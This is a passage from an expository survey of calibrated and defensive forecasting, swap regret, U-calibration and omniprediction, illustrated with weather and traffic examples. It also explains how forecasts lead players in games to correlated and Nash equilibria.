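where *n*(*E*) is the expected number of days in the event. Apart from the logarithms, this is as good as a forecaster could do if the outcomes were independent random draws with known chances. The number of events hardly matters. With one quantity to forecast and 10,000 days, going from ten events to a million raises the square-root term by about 40%. The computing time does grow with the number of events, but only polynomially.

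The bound holds on average over the forecaster's random draws. An adversary who reacts to the drawn forecasts might do more harm than this bound allows. Rivkin and colleagues prove that a similar bound holds with high probability even against such an adversary.

### Choosing among several options

Suppose an investor puts her money into one of *n* funds each day and afterwards sees every fund's payoff, which lies between −1 and 1. The forecaster predicts all *n* payoffs, and the investor picks the fund with the highest prediction. Each fund has one event, which consists of the days on which that fund has the highest prediction.

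If she picks fund *i* on *n*ᵢ days, the bias over those days is of order √(*n*ᵢ ln(*nT*)), apart from a smaller term. The earlier bound then limits her average swap regret:

$$\frac{2}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{n_i\ln(nT)}\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(nT)}{T}} .$$

Ignoring constant factors, the square root for ten funds is about 0.11 after 10,000 days and 0.013 after a million. Fully calibrating the same forecasts would be hopeless, because ten possible levels for each of ten funds make ten billion different forecasts.

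Blum and Mansour had already matched this swap regret in 2007 with an algorithm that chooses actions directly, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor. The advantage of using forecasts is that the forecaster can provide further guarantees by adding events to the list. For example, if the investor also wants low swap regret on the days after a market fall, the forecaster adds, for each fund, an event restricted to those days. With *g* such groups of days, her swap regret within a group *G* that has included *T*(*G*) days so far is of order √(*n* ln(*ngT*)/*T*(*G*)).

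The method requires knowing how well every option would have done. An investor can look up the returns of funds she didn't choose, but a doctor rarely learns how a patient would have done on another treatment.

### Choosing a route

There can be too many options to list an event for each. A city of 20 by 20 square blocks has 840 road segments, but about 138 billion routes between opposite corners that never turn away from the destination. Noarov and colleagues avoid listing routes by forecasting the delay on each segment. Each segment has an event made up of the days when the commuter's chosen route includes it, and one more event contains all days.

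Three observations show that these 841 events are enough to compare the commuter with any fixed route:

- For each road, the forecasts are right on average over the days when she uses it. Her total predicted travel time is therefore close to her total actual time.
- For each road, the forecasts are also right on average over all days. The total predicted time for any fixed route is therefore close to what that route would actually have taken.
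- Every day she takes the route with the shortest predicted time, so her predicted total is no higher than that of any fixed route.

Her actual total can't be much higher than that of the best fixed route, so her external regret is small. The argument relies on travel times adding up along a route. It doesn't show that her swap regret is low, which would involve an event for each route she might take.

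The forecaster can extend the comparison to chosen groups of days, such as rainy days on which a commuter's route includes a toll road. Several commuters with different destinations, or different feelings about tolls, can also share forecasts. For a known list of *m* commuters, the running time grows in proportion to *m*, while the regret bound grows only logarithmically in *m*.

For *n* roads and *T* days, the bound on average regret is of order *n*√(ln(*nT*)/*T*). In the city with 840 segments, if the delay on each segment is at most one minute and the hidden constant is 1, the bound is 98 minutes after 1,000 days, although no direct trip can take more than 40 minutes. Real commuters may do far better than this worst case, but the bound alone is too loose to be useful to them for many years.

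### Forecasts as bookkeeping

The stallholder's forecasting algorithm does not refer to the weather. It only ever announces 0%, 100% or a figure close to 20%, and chooses between them by looking at past errors. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes this kind of forecasting as bookkeeping. It recommends the approach but acknowledges that the predictions arise "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes". The name "defensive forecasting" comes from work by Vovk and colleagues in 2005.

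Their simplest example is a test that checks only whether a forecaster's average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can pass it by repeating yesterday's weather, announcing 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one. Apart from the first and last days, the forecasts are the same ones and zeros as the outcomes, shifted by a day, so after *T* days the two averages differ by at most 1/*T*.

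Following these forecasts can be very costly. Suppose wet and dry days alternate for 100 days, starting with a wet one, and the first forecast is 0%. The forecasts then alternate between 100% and 0%. They average 50%, and it rains on 50% of the days, so the forecaster gets a perfect score even though every forecast is wrong. The stallholder hires a cover on all 50 dry days and loses her goods on all 50 wet ones, which costs her 6,000. Hiring a cover every day would have cost 2,000. Testing the forecasts separately on the days she hired a cover and the days she didn't would have exposed the problem.

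The general recipe for passing a test is the same in every case. Let *F*(*p*, *y*) be the list of errors that the test counts when the forecast is *p* and the outcome is *y*, and let *S* be the sum of these lists so far. The forecaster looks for a forecast with

$$F(p,y)\cdot S\le 0\quad\text{for every outcome } y,$$

so that new errors never add to the old ones. When we expand the square of *S* + *F*, the cross term is then zero or negative. If no single list is longer than *M*, the squared length of the sum grows by at most *M*² a day, and the average error after *T* days is at most *M*/√*T*.

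For yes-or-no outcomes, such a forecast always exists if the test weights each error by a continuous function of the forecast. The forecaster then doesn't need to randomise, even if the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. But a test based on best-response regions uses weights that jump at the edges of those regions, so the stallholder's forecaster has to randomise between forecasts on either side of her threshold.

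### What the guarantee is worth

Perdomo and Recht separate the accounting from the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which the guarantee doesn't need. For the same reason, the guarantee gives the stallholder no reason to think the forecaster can tell a wet day from a dry one.

Bookkeeping protects her against doing badly compared with simple alternatives. Suppose the chance of rain is 26% every day, independently of what came before. No forecaster who looks only at past weather can bring her average cost below 20 a day, the price of always hiring a cover. The forecaster behind her original log, who could tell that rain was more likely on some days than on others, brought it down to 15. Bookkeeping only ensures that she won't end up paying much more than 20. That guarantee is still useful in case a trusted model breaks down, because it holds even if no one notices the failure.

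A forecaster can add knowledge of the subject without giving up the guarantee, for example by using it to choose the events. In the earlier example of grey and bright mornings, the stallholder cut her average cost from 20 a day to 15 by looking at the sky as well as the forecast. If the forecaster can see the sky and uses separate events for the two kinds of morning, the stallholder should get close to 15 by following the forecast alone.

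Another way is to start from one or more models that already forecast well and correct their biases. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* uses similar game-theoretic tools to recalibrate existing forecasters without making their predictions worse. Noarov and colleagues can also choose events so that the new forecasts have a Brier score about as good as that of the best model on a given list.

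### Training a predictor for one decision

Other researchers build knowledge of the decision into the model from the start. Noarov and colleagues compare their design with one such approach, *predict-then-optimise*, for which they cite Elmachtoub and Grigas. Its users train a predictor on past cases and feed its predictions into a particular optimisation problem, such as choosing a route. They train it to make the resulting decisions as good as possible.

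This is different from making the forecasts as accurate as possible. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60% and the forecast is 21%. The stallholder hires a cover either way, so the 39-point error costs her nothing. If the true chance is 25% and the forecast is 19%, an error of only six points makes her go without a cover and costs her 5 on average. Training on squared error would concentrate on the larger error rather than the one that costs her money. Training on her costs would reverse this, but they jump at the threshold, which makes them awkward to train on directly, so researchers use a smoother substitute.

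A predictor trained in this way may be useless to anyone else. A forecast of 21% on a day with a 60% chance of rain would badly mislead the trader who should protect his goods only above 50%. The guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. In return, the predictor is designed to lead to the best decisions that anyone could make from the available data, a much higher standard than low regret. It is probably the better choice for a hospital with one decision to make, plenty of old records and a stable patient population. A traffic service whose users have different destinations, and whose roads change from month to month, has more reason to use forecasts that are unbiased on all of its users' events.

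## One forecast for many people whose aims are unknown

A national weather service publishes the same forecast for everyone. It can't list its users' best-response regions, because it doesn't know who they are, what they can do about rain or how much rain harms them. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* treats this problem as a repeated game. Each day the service announces one forecast, any number of users best-respond to it, and then everyone sees the outcome. The service aims to give every user low regret without ever learning their payoffs.

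A user could also get low regret by running her own learning algorithm. Blum and Mansour's 2007 algorithm limits the total swap regret of someone with *k* actions to about √(*kT*) over *T* days, ignoring logarithmic factors. But she would have to record every outcome, work out what each of her actions would have earned, and update her plan. With a suitable public forecast, she only has to find her best response to it. Rivkin and colleagues give the example of a commuter in a country she knows very little about.

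In return, the user's payoffs must be bounded and linear in the quantity forecast, and she must break ties the same way each time. She also has to follow the forecasts for the whole period, because the bounds cover only the complete record. A commuter who visits for a week might arrive just as the forecaster is compensating for earlier errors, and she could then do very badly by following the forecasts.

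### Low external regret for everyone

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that a service's forecasts can earn a good Brier score without benefiting every user. In a version of the paper's example, it rains on 50 of 100 days and the forecaster announces only 0% or 100%. The forecast is right on 40 of the wet days and 40 of the dry ones. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for announcing 50% every day. The stallholder pays 20 a day to hire a cover and loses 100 if she goes without one in the rain. Following the forecast costs her 2,000 over the 100 days, the same as always hiring a cover. For a trader who faces the same loss but pays only 10 for a cover, following the forecast costs 1,500 and always hiring a cover costs 1,000. Under any bounded proper scoring rule, forecasts can score as well as announcing the overall frequency every day and still leave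 some user with a large regret.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measure a forecaster by its *U-calibration error*, the largest external regret of any user whose payoffs stay within a fixed range. There are infinitely many such users, but the forecaster needs to consider only those with two actions, because a user with more actions is equivalent to several two-action users, one for each threshold at which she switches actions.

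The trader chooses between no cover, a partial cover and a full one. Moving from none to partial costs her 10 and saves 45 if it rains. Moving from partial to full costs another 20 and saves another 55. Her external regret on the altered log is −865, which is the sum of the regrets of two users with two actions each. One can pay 10 to avoid a loss of 45 and has a regret of −275, and the other can pay 20 to avoid a loss of 55 and has a regret of −590. In general, the largest regret of any user is at most twice the largest regret of any two-action user.

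Their algorithm, ForecastHedge, draws a random forecast that depends only on how often it has rained. If the frequency of rain over the first *n* days is *x̄*, the forecaster arranges the draw so that for every threshold *v* below 1,

$$P(\text{forecast}\le v)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2n(v-\bar x)/\sqrt T\big)} .$$

The right-hand side is the probability that someone with threshold *v* would go without protection if she ran Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that favours actions with higher past payoffs. Every two-action user who trusts the forecast therefore behaves as if she were running Hedge with her own payoffs. Suppose the forecaster plans for 10,000 days and it rains on a steady 26% of them. The probability that the stallholder goes without a cover is 47% after 100 days and 5% after 2,500 days.

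Each user's total external regret is then at most of order √*T*. A forecaster who aimed for full calibration couldn't guarantee this by bounding the calibration error, since an adversary can force that error up to at least *T*^0.544. But users learn nothing about tomorrow's weather from ForecastHedge. After the first 100 days in this example, more than half of its forecasts would be either 0% or 100%.

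For *K* possible outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues count how often each has occurred, add a random whole number between 0 and √*T* to each count, and announce the resulting shares as the forecast. Each user's expected total regret is then at most of order *K*√*T*. Forecasting each outcome separately would not guarantee low regret, even with perfect calibration. Suppose a café earns 5 in sun, 3 in rain and 0 in snow if it serves outdoors, and 3, 6 and 5 if it serves indoors. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a nine-day cycle in which the forecasts for each kind of weather, taken separately, are calibrated. But one day's forecast is two-thirds sun and one-third rain, so the café serves outdoors, and it rains. The café earns 39 over the cycle and would have earned 42 by always serving indoors.

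### Why external regret may not be enough

A user with low external regret can still make the same costly mistake repeatedly. In an example from Hu and Wu, half the days are wet, and the forecast is 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry one. No user would do better with a fixed action, so the U-calibration error is zero. Suppose the stallholder can also hire the tarpaulin, which costs 8 and cuts her loss in the rain to 30. She hires the full cover when the forecast is 75% and the tarpaulin when it is 25%, and pays 14 a day on average, compared with 20 for her best fixed action. But it never rains on the days she hires the tarpaulin, so going without it would save her an average of 4 a day.

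The tarpaulin example suggests that low swap regret is useful even when the outcome is the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues see a clear use for it when a strategic opponent chooses the outcome, but find no obvious benefit in the case of weather. A user who kept records would soon notice her mistake, but the public forecast is meant for people who don't.

### Every interval on a grid

Forecasts guarantee every user low swap regret if they are right on average over each user's best-response regions. Roth and Shi observe that the forecaster can cover everyone's regions without knowing whose they are. Every region is convex, so when the forecast is a probability of rain, every region is an interval. If the forecaster uses only 100 different probabilities, they form 5,050 intervals, compared with about 10^30 possible sets. The forecaster can list all the intervals, which include every region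 of every possible user, and use Noarov and colleagues' algorithm to keep the bias over each one small.

A user with *k* actions has total swap regret of at most order *k*√*T*, apart from logarithms. Swap regret can become this low before the forecasts are fully calibrated, because small calibration errors cause users very little swap regret. This is consistent with the fact that following forecasts is free of swap regret for everyone only if the forecasts are calibrated. In the guessing task, where every miscalibration causes swap regret, average swap regret is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, so an average swap regret of 0.01 after 10,000 days is compatible with an average gap of 0.1. Roth and Shi's bound is also useless for anyone with √*T* or more actions, including anyone in the guessing task, which has a separate action for every forecast.

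For yes-or-no outcomes, Hu and Wu remove the bound's dependence on the number of actions. Their forecaster chooses from slightly fewer than √*T* evenly spaced probabilities and controls the bias of each one separately. If it forecasts rain with probability *q* on *n* days, the gap between *q* and the frequency of rain on those days is at most about *α*/√*n*, where *α* grows only with the square root of log *T*.

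Consider a user with threshold *μ*. The forecast *q* misleads her only if the frequency of rain lies on the other side of *μ*. Her loss on each of those days is then proportional to how far the frequency lies beyond *μ*, which is at most the gap minus the distance from *q* to *μ*. Apart from a constant factor, the total for that forecast is at most

$$n\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}-|q-\mu|\Big)=\alpha\sqrt n-n\,|q-\mu|\;\le\;\frac{\alpha^2}{4\,|q-\mu|},$$

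however often the forecaster uses it. With *m* evenly spaced figures, the distances on each side of her threshold are roughly 1/*m*, 2/*m*, 3/*m* and so on. The sum of the bounds is then about *α*²*m* times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like *α*²*m* log *m*. The nearest figure, which may be right at her threshold, needs a separate bound of *α*√*T*. Altogether, her total loss is at most of order √*T* log *T*.

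A user with many actions again corresponds to a weighted combination of two-action users, so the bound applies to her too. The same bound holds for forecast-level regret, which is at least as large as swap regret. No forecaster can improve the bound by more than its logarithmic factor, because an adversary can always decide the weather by tossing a coin, which forces regret of order √*T*.

### Triangles in two dimensions

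A service that forecasts the chances of rain, snow and dry weather has to announce two independent numbers, and the forecasts for which a given action is a user's best response form a polygon. Roth and Shi again listed every possible region, but the number of convex polygons on an *m* by *m* grid grows exponentially in *m*^(2/3). A finer grid reduces the rounding error but makes the list longer. The grid size that best balanced the two gave a total swap regret of order *kT*^(5/8), with a running time exponential in a power of *T*.

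Rivkin and colleagues use a list of triangles instead. A user with *k* actions has at most *k* regions, which, like countries on a map, have at most about 3*k* borders, so she can cut them into a number of triangles proportional to *k*. The bias over a region is at most the sum of the biases over its triangles, so every user is protected if the bias over every possible triangle is small. Three straight lines define a triangle, so the number of triangles grows only as a power of the number of points on the grid.

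This brings total swap regret down to order √(*kT*), apart from logarithms. For four actions and 10,000 days, if the hidden constants are 1, the average regret falls from 0.13 to 0.02. The forecaster doesn't need to know *k*, and with high probability the bound holds for all users at once. It matches the bound Blum and Mansour's algorithm achieves for a single user who knows her own payoffs. The running time is now polynomial in *T* but far from practical. With Rivkin and colleagues' grid, their counting method allows for up to about *T*^36 triangles, or 10^72 for a record of 100 days.

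### Partitions in higher dimensions

The number of triangle-like pieces needed to build the regions grows quickly with the number of quantities to forecast. For *d* quantities, it is of order *k* to the power *d*/2, with the exponent rounded up. Rivkin and colleagues therefore consider all of a user's regions at once instead. Each user divides the grid of forecasts into *k* regions, and the forecaster controls the total bias across them for every division a user could make.

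There are infinitely many payoff functions, but they lead to a limited number of divisions. A payoff function with *k* actions has *k*(*d* + 1) coefficients, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. For each forecast on the grid and each pair of actions, the payoff functions that make the two actions equally good form a flat surface in this space. These surfaces cut the space into cells, and users in the same cell respond identically to every forecast. If there are *n* forecasts on the grid, the number of cells is at most

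$$(nk^2)^{k(d+1)} .$$

For a doctor with three treatments and seven possible diagnoses, this allows up to about 10^524 divisions over 10,000 cases. The regret bound depends on this number only through its logarithm, so total swap regret is still of order *d*√(*kT*), ignoring logarithmic factors and the steepness of the payoffs. But the forecaster has to know an upper limit on *k* in advance. The algorithm also goes through the divisions one by one, so although the result shows that good forecasts exist, nobody could compute them this way for the doctor.

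Rivkin and colleagues also explain why it will be hard to remove the number of actions, *k*, from the bound. They construct a user with up to 2*T* actions whose swap regret is half the total squared calibration error. If a forecaster could limit everyone's swap regret to order *T*^(1−*δ*) for some fixed *δ*, with no dependence on *k*, its total calibration error would be at most order *T*^(1−*δ*/2) for any fixed number of dimensions. This would be a breakthrough, because the exponents of the best known methods approach 1 as the number of dimensions grows. The argument doesn't show that such a forecaster is impossible, and it doesn't rule out a bound with a smaller power of *k* than the square root.

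### A known list of payoff functions

The service's task is easier if it knows that everyone has one of *N* payoff functions. It can then list the regions of each function and ignore all others. Roth and Shi give the bound on average swap regret as order

$$L\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ln(dNkT)}{T}},$$

where *L* measures the steepness of the payoffs. The number of people doesn't matter, and the number of different payoff functions enters only through a logarithm.

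Rivkin and colleagues' regret bound for unknown payoffs is larger by a factor of about *d*, so not knowing what users want increases regret surprisingly little. It increases computation much more, but a service with a few thousand known types of user can still run the algorithm because the running time is polynomial in the number of types.

Even if the service lists a representative sample of payoff functions, its forecasts can fail badly for people outside the sample who best-respond exactly. In a version of Roth and Shi's example, the forecast is 49% on odd days, which are all wet, and 51% on even days, which are all dry. Someone with a threshold of 49% protects every day. The forecasts are unbiased for her, because they average 50% over those days and half of the days are wet. Someone with a threshold of 50% has almost the same payoff function, but goes without protection on every wet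 day and protects on every dry one.

### Users who respond less sharply

Before Rivkin and colleagues' result, Roth and Shi avoided this problem by changing what they assumed about users. In one version, each user rounds her payoff function to the nearest one on the forecaster's list and best-responds to that. She loses at most about 2/√*T* a day by rounding. Roth and Shi admit that this behaviour may be unrealistic, since a user would need to know the forecaster's list and deliberately act on slightly wrong payoffs.

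Their other version assumes *logistic response*, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its predicted payoff, at a rate *η*. Tang and colleagues use the same randomised choice, and economists have long used it to model people who make small mistakes. It makes users with similar payoff functions behave similarly, so a representative list works. With *k* actions, the user's average predicted payoff is at most (ln *k* + 1)/*η* below that of the best response. In the theorem, *η* is large enough to keep this loss to 1/√*T*. For four actions and 10,000 days, *η* is about 240, so a user chooses an action about 11 times as often as one whose predicted payoff is 0.01 lower.

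| How users respond | Total swap regret for *d* quantities | What the forecaster must know |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | *d*√(*kT*) | Largest number of actions |
| Exactly, with rounded payoffs | *k*√(*dT*) | Largest number of actions |
| Logistically | *k*^(3/2) √*d* *T*^(2/3) | Largest number of actions and *η* |

The table leaves out logarithms and the steepness of the payoffs. Logistic response has a worse rate because the forecaster has to keep forecasts unbiased over the days when a user's probability of choosing an action falls within a narrow band, such as 30% to 31%. Narrower bands describe her behaviour more precisely but contain fewer days each. Rivkin and colleagues show that the worse rate is avoidable for users who respond exactly. Their method lists the possible patterns of behaviour on the grid instead of listing approximate payoffs, so every user's behaviour matches an entry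 on the list.

### Omniprediction

The forecasts above protect users against rules that swap their actions or relabel the forecast. A service that can see the clouds should do better than that. *Omniprediction*, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares each user with a class of benchmark rules that can use such features. Let *X* be the features, *𝓒* the class of benchmark rules and *𝓛* the family of users' losses. A predictor *p* is an *omnipredictor* if, for every loss *ℓ* in *𝓛*,

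$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(a^*_\ell(p(X)),Y)\big]\le\min_{c\in\mathcal C}\mathbb E\big[\ell(c(X),Y)\big]+\varepsilon,$$

where *a*\**ℓ* is the best response for someone with loss *ℓ*. The best benchmark rule may be different for each user, but one predictor has to match all of them. As *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) points out, a decision maker can even choose her loss function after the predictor has been trained.

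In the earlier example of grey and bright mornings, a forecast of 50% every day leaves nobody with external regret, and the stallholder pays 20 a day. If the benchmark class includes the rule "hire a cover on grey mornings", which costs 15 a day on average, an omnipredictor has to bring her cost down to about 15.

*Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* uses a version of omniprediction for sequences, which compares a user's total loss with that of her best benchmark rule in hindsight. If the only benchmark rules are constant forecasts, this is the same comparison as in U-calibration. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) covers more than two outcomes, for sequences and for independent cases.

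The amount of data omniprediction needs depends on the benchmark class. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) shows that if the class contains every possible rule, omniprediction is equivalent to estimating the true probabilities, which takes a great deal of data. With a restricted class, the best methods need about as much data for all proper losses together as for a single one, up to logarithmic factors. A service with such a class therefore saves little data by serving only one kind of user.

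### Comparing one user with another

All these guarantees compare a user's payoffs with those she could have had by acting differently. They also measure her payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, which hides differences in what people have at stake. An average regret of 0.01 amounts to 1 a day for the stallholder, who risks 100, and 500 a day for an orchard owner who risks 50,000.

Low regret for every user doesn't determine which forecasts would do the most good overall. In the earlier ten-day example, neither of the two calibrated forecasters left any user with regret, but the stallholder paid less with one and the trader with the more expensive cover paid less with the other. A service that can publish only one of these forecasts has to decide whose losses matter more.

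A forecaster can also serve some groups much better than others. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that a predictor is an omnipredictor if each of its forecasts lies between an existing omnipredictor's forecast and the true probability. A weather service that is an omnipredictor could therefore make its forecasts match the true probabilities for coastal towns, leave them unchanged for inland towns, and still be an omnipredictor.

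## What happens when everyone who follows the forecast affects everyone else

The stallholder's choice of cover has no effect on the rain, but the journey of a driver who follows a traffic forecast depends on where other drivers go, and they may be following a forecast too. Game theorists call such a situation a *game* and describe it by listing the players, the actions open to each, and every player's payoff for each combination of actions. Each player needs to forecast what all the others will do.

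A forecast that gives a probability for every combination of the other players' actions meets the linearity condition in any game, so a player who best-responds to such forecasts has no regret if they are calibrated. The open question is how the players behave as a group when they all do this.

### Correlated equilibrium

Suppose two drivers meet at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge, and each can go or yield. Game theorists call a game with payoffs like these Chicken. The first number in each cell is the eastern driver's payoff.

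| | West yields | West goes |
|---|---|---|
| East yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| East goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's action is a best response to what the others do. Players may randomise, but independently of each other. Chicken has three such equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other yields. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3, which makes the other indifferent between going and yielding, and each earns 4.67 on average.

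Suppose an umpire picks one of three combinations with equal probability: both yield, only East goes, or only West goes. The umpire tells each driver only her own action. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, so she earns 7 by going and would earn 6 by yielding. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or go, so she earns 4 on average by yielding and would earn 3.5 by going. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each earns 5 on average.

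This is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of the combination of actions *a*, let *a*ᵢ be player *i*'s part in it, and let *a*₋ᵢ be everyone else's. Then *D* is a correlated equilibrium if

$$\sum_a D(a)\,u_i(\phi(a_i),a_{-i})\;\le\;\sum_a D(a)\,u_i(a)$$

for every player *i* and every swap rule *φ*. The umpire's scheme is not a Nash equilibrium, because the drivers' actions are not independent. Each goes a third of the time, so independent drivers would crash in one round out of nine, and these two never do. It isn't a mixture of Nash equilibria either. The two equilibria without crashes never have both drivers yielding, and the third has crashes.

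### From calibrated forecasts to correlated equilibrium

Players can arrive at a correlated equilibrium without an umpire. By the theorem of Foster and Vohra mentioned earlier, it is enough that every player best-responds to calibrated forecasts of the others' play, with a fixed rule for ties. Let *D*ₜ(*a*) be the share of the first *T* rounds in which the players chose the combination *a*. As *T* grows, *D*ₜ approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Foster and Vohra's proof uses best-response regions, but a proof using swap regret is shorter.

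1. Each player's forecasts are calibrated, so her forecast-level regret tends to zero. Foster and Hart proved this for every bounded payoff function.
2. Swap regret is never more than forecast-level regret, so it tends to zero too. In terms of the record, player *i*'s swap regret is
$$\max_\phi\sum_a D_T(a)\,\big[u_i(\phi(a_i),a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big].$$
3. This is exactly the amount by which the record violates player *i*'s condition for a correlated equilibrium. If the record kept returning to places some fixed distance from the set of correlated equilibria, it would come arbitrarily close to some distribution outside the set. That distribution would give some player positive swap regret, which contradicts the second step.

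The record of play doesn't have to settle on a single equilibrium, and calibration does little to determine which equilibria it reaches. Foster and Vohra show that in almost every game, suitable calibrated forecasts can lead to any correlated equilibrium. In an exception they give, a correlated equilibrium gives both players a payoff of 2, but it requires one of them to vary between two equally good actions. But she breaks ties by a fixed rule, so she always chooses the same action, and calibrated play gives both players a payoff of only 1.

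If players act on the forecast that the others will act as they have on average so far, their record of play may never come close to a correlated equilibrium. This happens in a game that Lloyd Shapley constructed in 1964, where the players cycle through six combinations of actions, staying longer at each one every time round. In the same game, players with calibrated forecasts can reach a correlated equilibrium that gives the six combinations equal weight. Each player's payoff is then 1/2, compared with 1/3 in the only Nash equilibrium.

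The proof uses calibration only to remove swap regret, so a weaker guarantee that also removes it is enough. In a game with ten players and two actions each, a calibrated forecast for one player gives a probability to each of the 512 combinations of the others' actions. A forecaster like the one Noarov and colleagues designed can instead predict only the payoffs of the player's own two actions, keeping the bias low on the rounds when she chooses the first action and on those when she chooses the second.

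Players can also reach a correlated equilibrium without forecasts. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000), they switch between actions at random, with probabilities that depend on their regrets. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) shows that players necessarily reach a correlated equilibrium without any learning if they start from the same prior, maximise expected utility, and all know this about each other.

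### A forecast that everyone sees in advance

In Foster and Vohra's theorem, each player draws her own forecast in private. A traffic service that publishes one forecast for everybody is different, because drivers see the forecast before they take the actions it predicts. No such service can guarantee ordinary calibration, even by randomising, because an adversary who sees each drawn forecast can contradict it.

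Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, avoid the problem by relaxing the test. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30.01% chance of rain on 200 days, 10 of them wet, and a 29.99% chance on 100 other days, 80 of them wet. These forecasts are far from calibrated. But it rained on 90 of the 300 days, which is 30%, so the errors cancel if we treat the two figures as the same. *Smooth calibration* pools nearby forecasts in this way. With *p*ₜ for the forecast and *y*ₜ for the outcome, the score is

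$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{\sum_s \Lambda(p_s,p_t)\,(y_s-p_s)}{\sum_s \Lambda(p_s,p_t)}\right|,$$

where the weight Λ is 1 when the two forecasts are equal and falls gradually as they move apart. A typical choice falls in a straight line to zero at some distance *δ*.

As with the continuous tests described earlier, the forecaster doesn't need to randomise, even if others see the forecast first. Suppose an adversary makes the event happen only when the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%, so that the event happens every second day and all the forecasts are close to 50%.

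Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, give a method that works against any behaviour, which they first presented in 2004. The forecaster lays a grid over the possible forecasts and records the average past error near each grid point. The next step is to shift every grid point by its error and to shift the points in between by interpolation. This is a continuous map from the set of forecasts to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem at least one forecast stays where it is, and the forecaster announces that one. The past errors at the surrounding grid points cancel there, so the new error can't systematically add to the old ones. If *μ*ₜ(*v*) is the average error at grid point *v* after *T* rounds, then

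$$\sum_v\|\mu_T(v)\|^2\le\frac{9}{T}.$$

For yes-or-no outcomes, the best possible rate is now known. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, prove that an adversary can force a total smooth calibration error of order √*T* over *T* days. Their adversary makes rain more likely whenever there have been more wet days than forecast. A fair coin wouldn't be enough, because the forecaster could cancel past errors by adjusting later forecasts slightly. Against this adversary, the forecaster has to cancel the error by forecasting above the raised chance of rain, so the high forecasts turn out too high and, by the same reasoning, the low ones too low, which a smooth test can detect. Ji and Gu also cite a deterministic method whose forecasts are never further than 2√*T* + 1 in total from perfectly calibrated ones, or about 0.02 a day after 10,000 days.

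Smooth calibration doesn't protect everyone who best-responds exactly to the forecast. Suppose a trader pays 30 to hire a cover and loses 100 if she goes without one on a wet day, so her threshold for hiring is a 30% chance of rain. In the 300-day example, she hires a cover on the 200 mostly dry days and goes without on the 100 mostly wet ones, which costs her 14,000. Hiring a cover every day would have cost her 9,000, as would never hiring one.

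One solution is for her to respond smoothly, so that her probability of hiring a cover rises gradually as the forecast passes 30%. She then behaves almost identically on all 300 days and pays about 9,000. Kakade and Foster's solution is for each user to round the public forecast up or down at random, as in the soft-binned loss. The rounded forecasts are nearly calibrated in the ordinary sense, so the user can best-respond to them. Hart says in his slides *Calibrated Forecasts and Game Dynamics* (2018) that smooth calibration does "nothing good" for forecasting, since it only makes the test easier to pass, and that its value is in games.

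### Play close to a Nash equilibrium

Suppose all players see the same forecast *c* of the probabilities of everyone's actions, and each follows a fixed smooth rule that gives a nearly best response to it. Let *g*(*c*) be the probabilities with which they then act. Whenever the forecast is close to *c*, play is close to *g*(*c*), so a smoothly calibrated forecaster can use *c* often only if *g*(*c*) is close to *c*. Each player is then nearly best-responding to what the others are doing, so their play is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

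Suppose two drivers, East and West, are playing Chicken. Each yields if the forecast chance that the other will yield is 60% or less and goes if it is 70% or more. Between 60% and 70%, the driver's probability of going rises steadily from 0 to 1. Compared with exact best responses, this rule lowers a driver's payoff by at most about 0.03 a round. If the forecast is that each driver will yield with probability 90%, both go, so the forecaster can't keep announcing it and be right. Only three forecasts come true: East goes and West yields, West goes and East yields, or each yields with probability 7/11. The last is close to the exact equilibrium, in which each yields with probability 2/3.

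Kakade and Foster prove that if all players round the public forecast and best-respond to the rounded forecast, the record of joint play approaches the set of mixtures of approximate Nash equilibria. The forecast itself is close to one of these equilibria in most rounds. With smooth responses, Foster and Hart show that for any tolerance *ε*, play can be within *ε* of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain more than *ε* by changing her action, in at least 1 − *ε* of rounds in the long run. In 2021, Foster and Hart gave a simpler proof in which this share tends to 1 for any tolerance larger than the error in the players' responses.

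These results need more organisation than Foster and Vohra's. The players must all run the same forecasting procedure or rely on what Foster and Hart call a "central bureau of statistics" to publish the forecasts. The procedure must forecast everyone's play together, because the argument fails if each player has a separate procedure. Everyone must see what everyone else did in every round and must keep responding in the same way. But neither the forecaster nor any player needs to know the other players' payoffs.

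The error bound for Kakade and Foster's method can take an extremely long time to become small. With two drivers who have two actions each, the method needs a grid of at least 400 points to keep neighbouring forecasts within 0.1 of each other, counting the differences in all entries. The part of the error bound that shrinks over time then takes at least 360,000 rounds to fall to 0.1. With ten such drivers, there are 1,024 combinations of actions and the grid needs more than 10^700 points.

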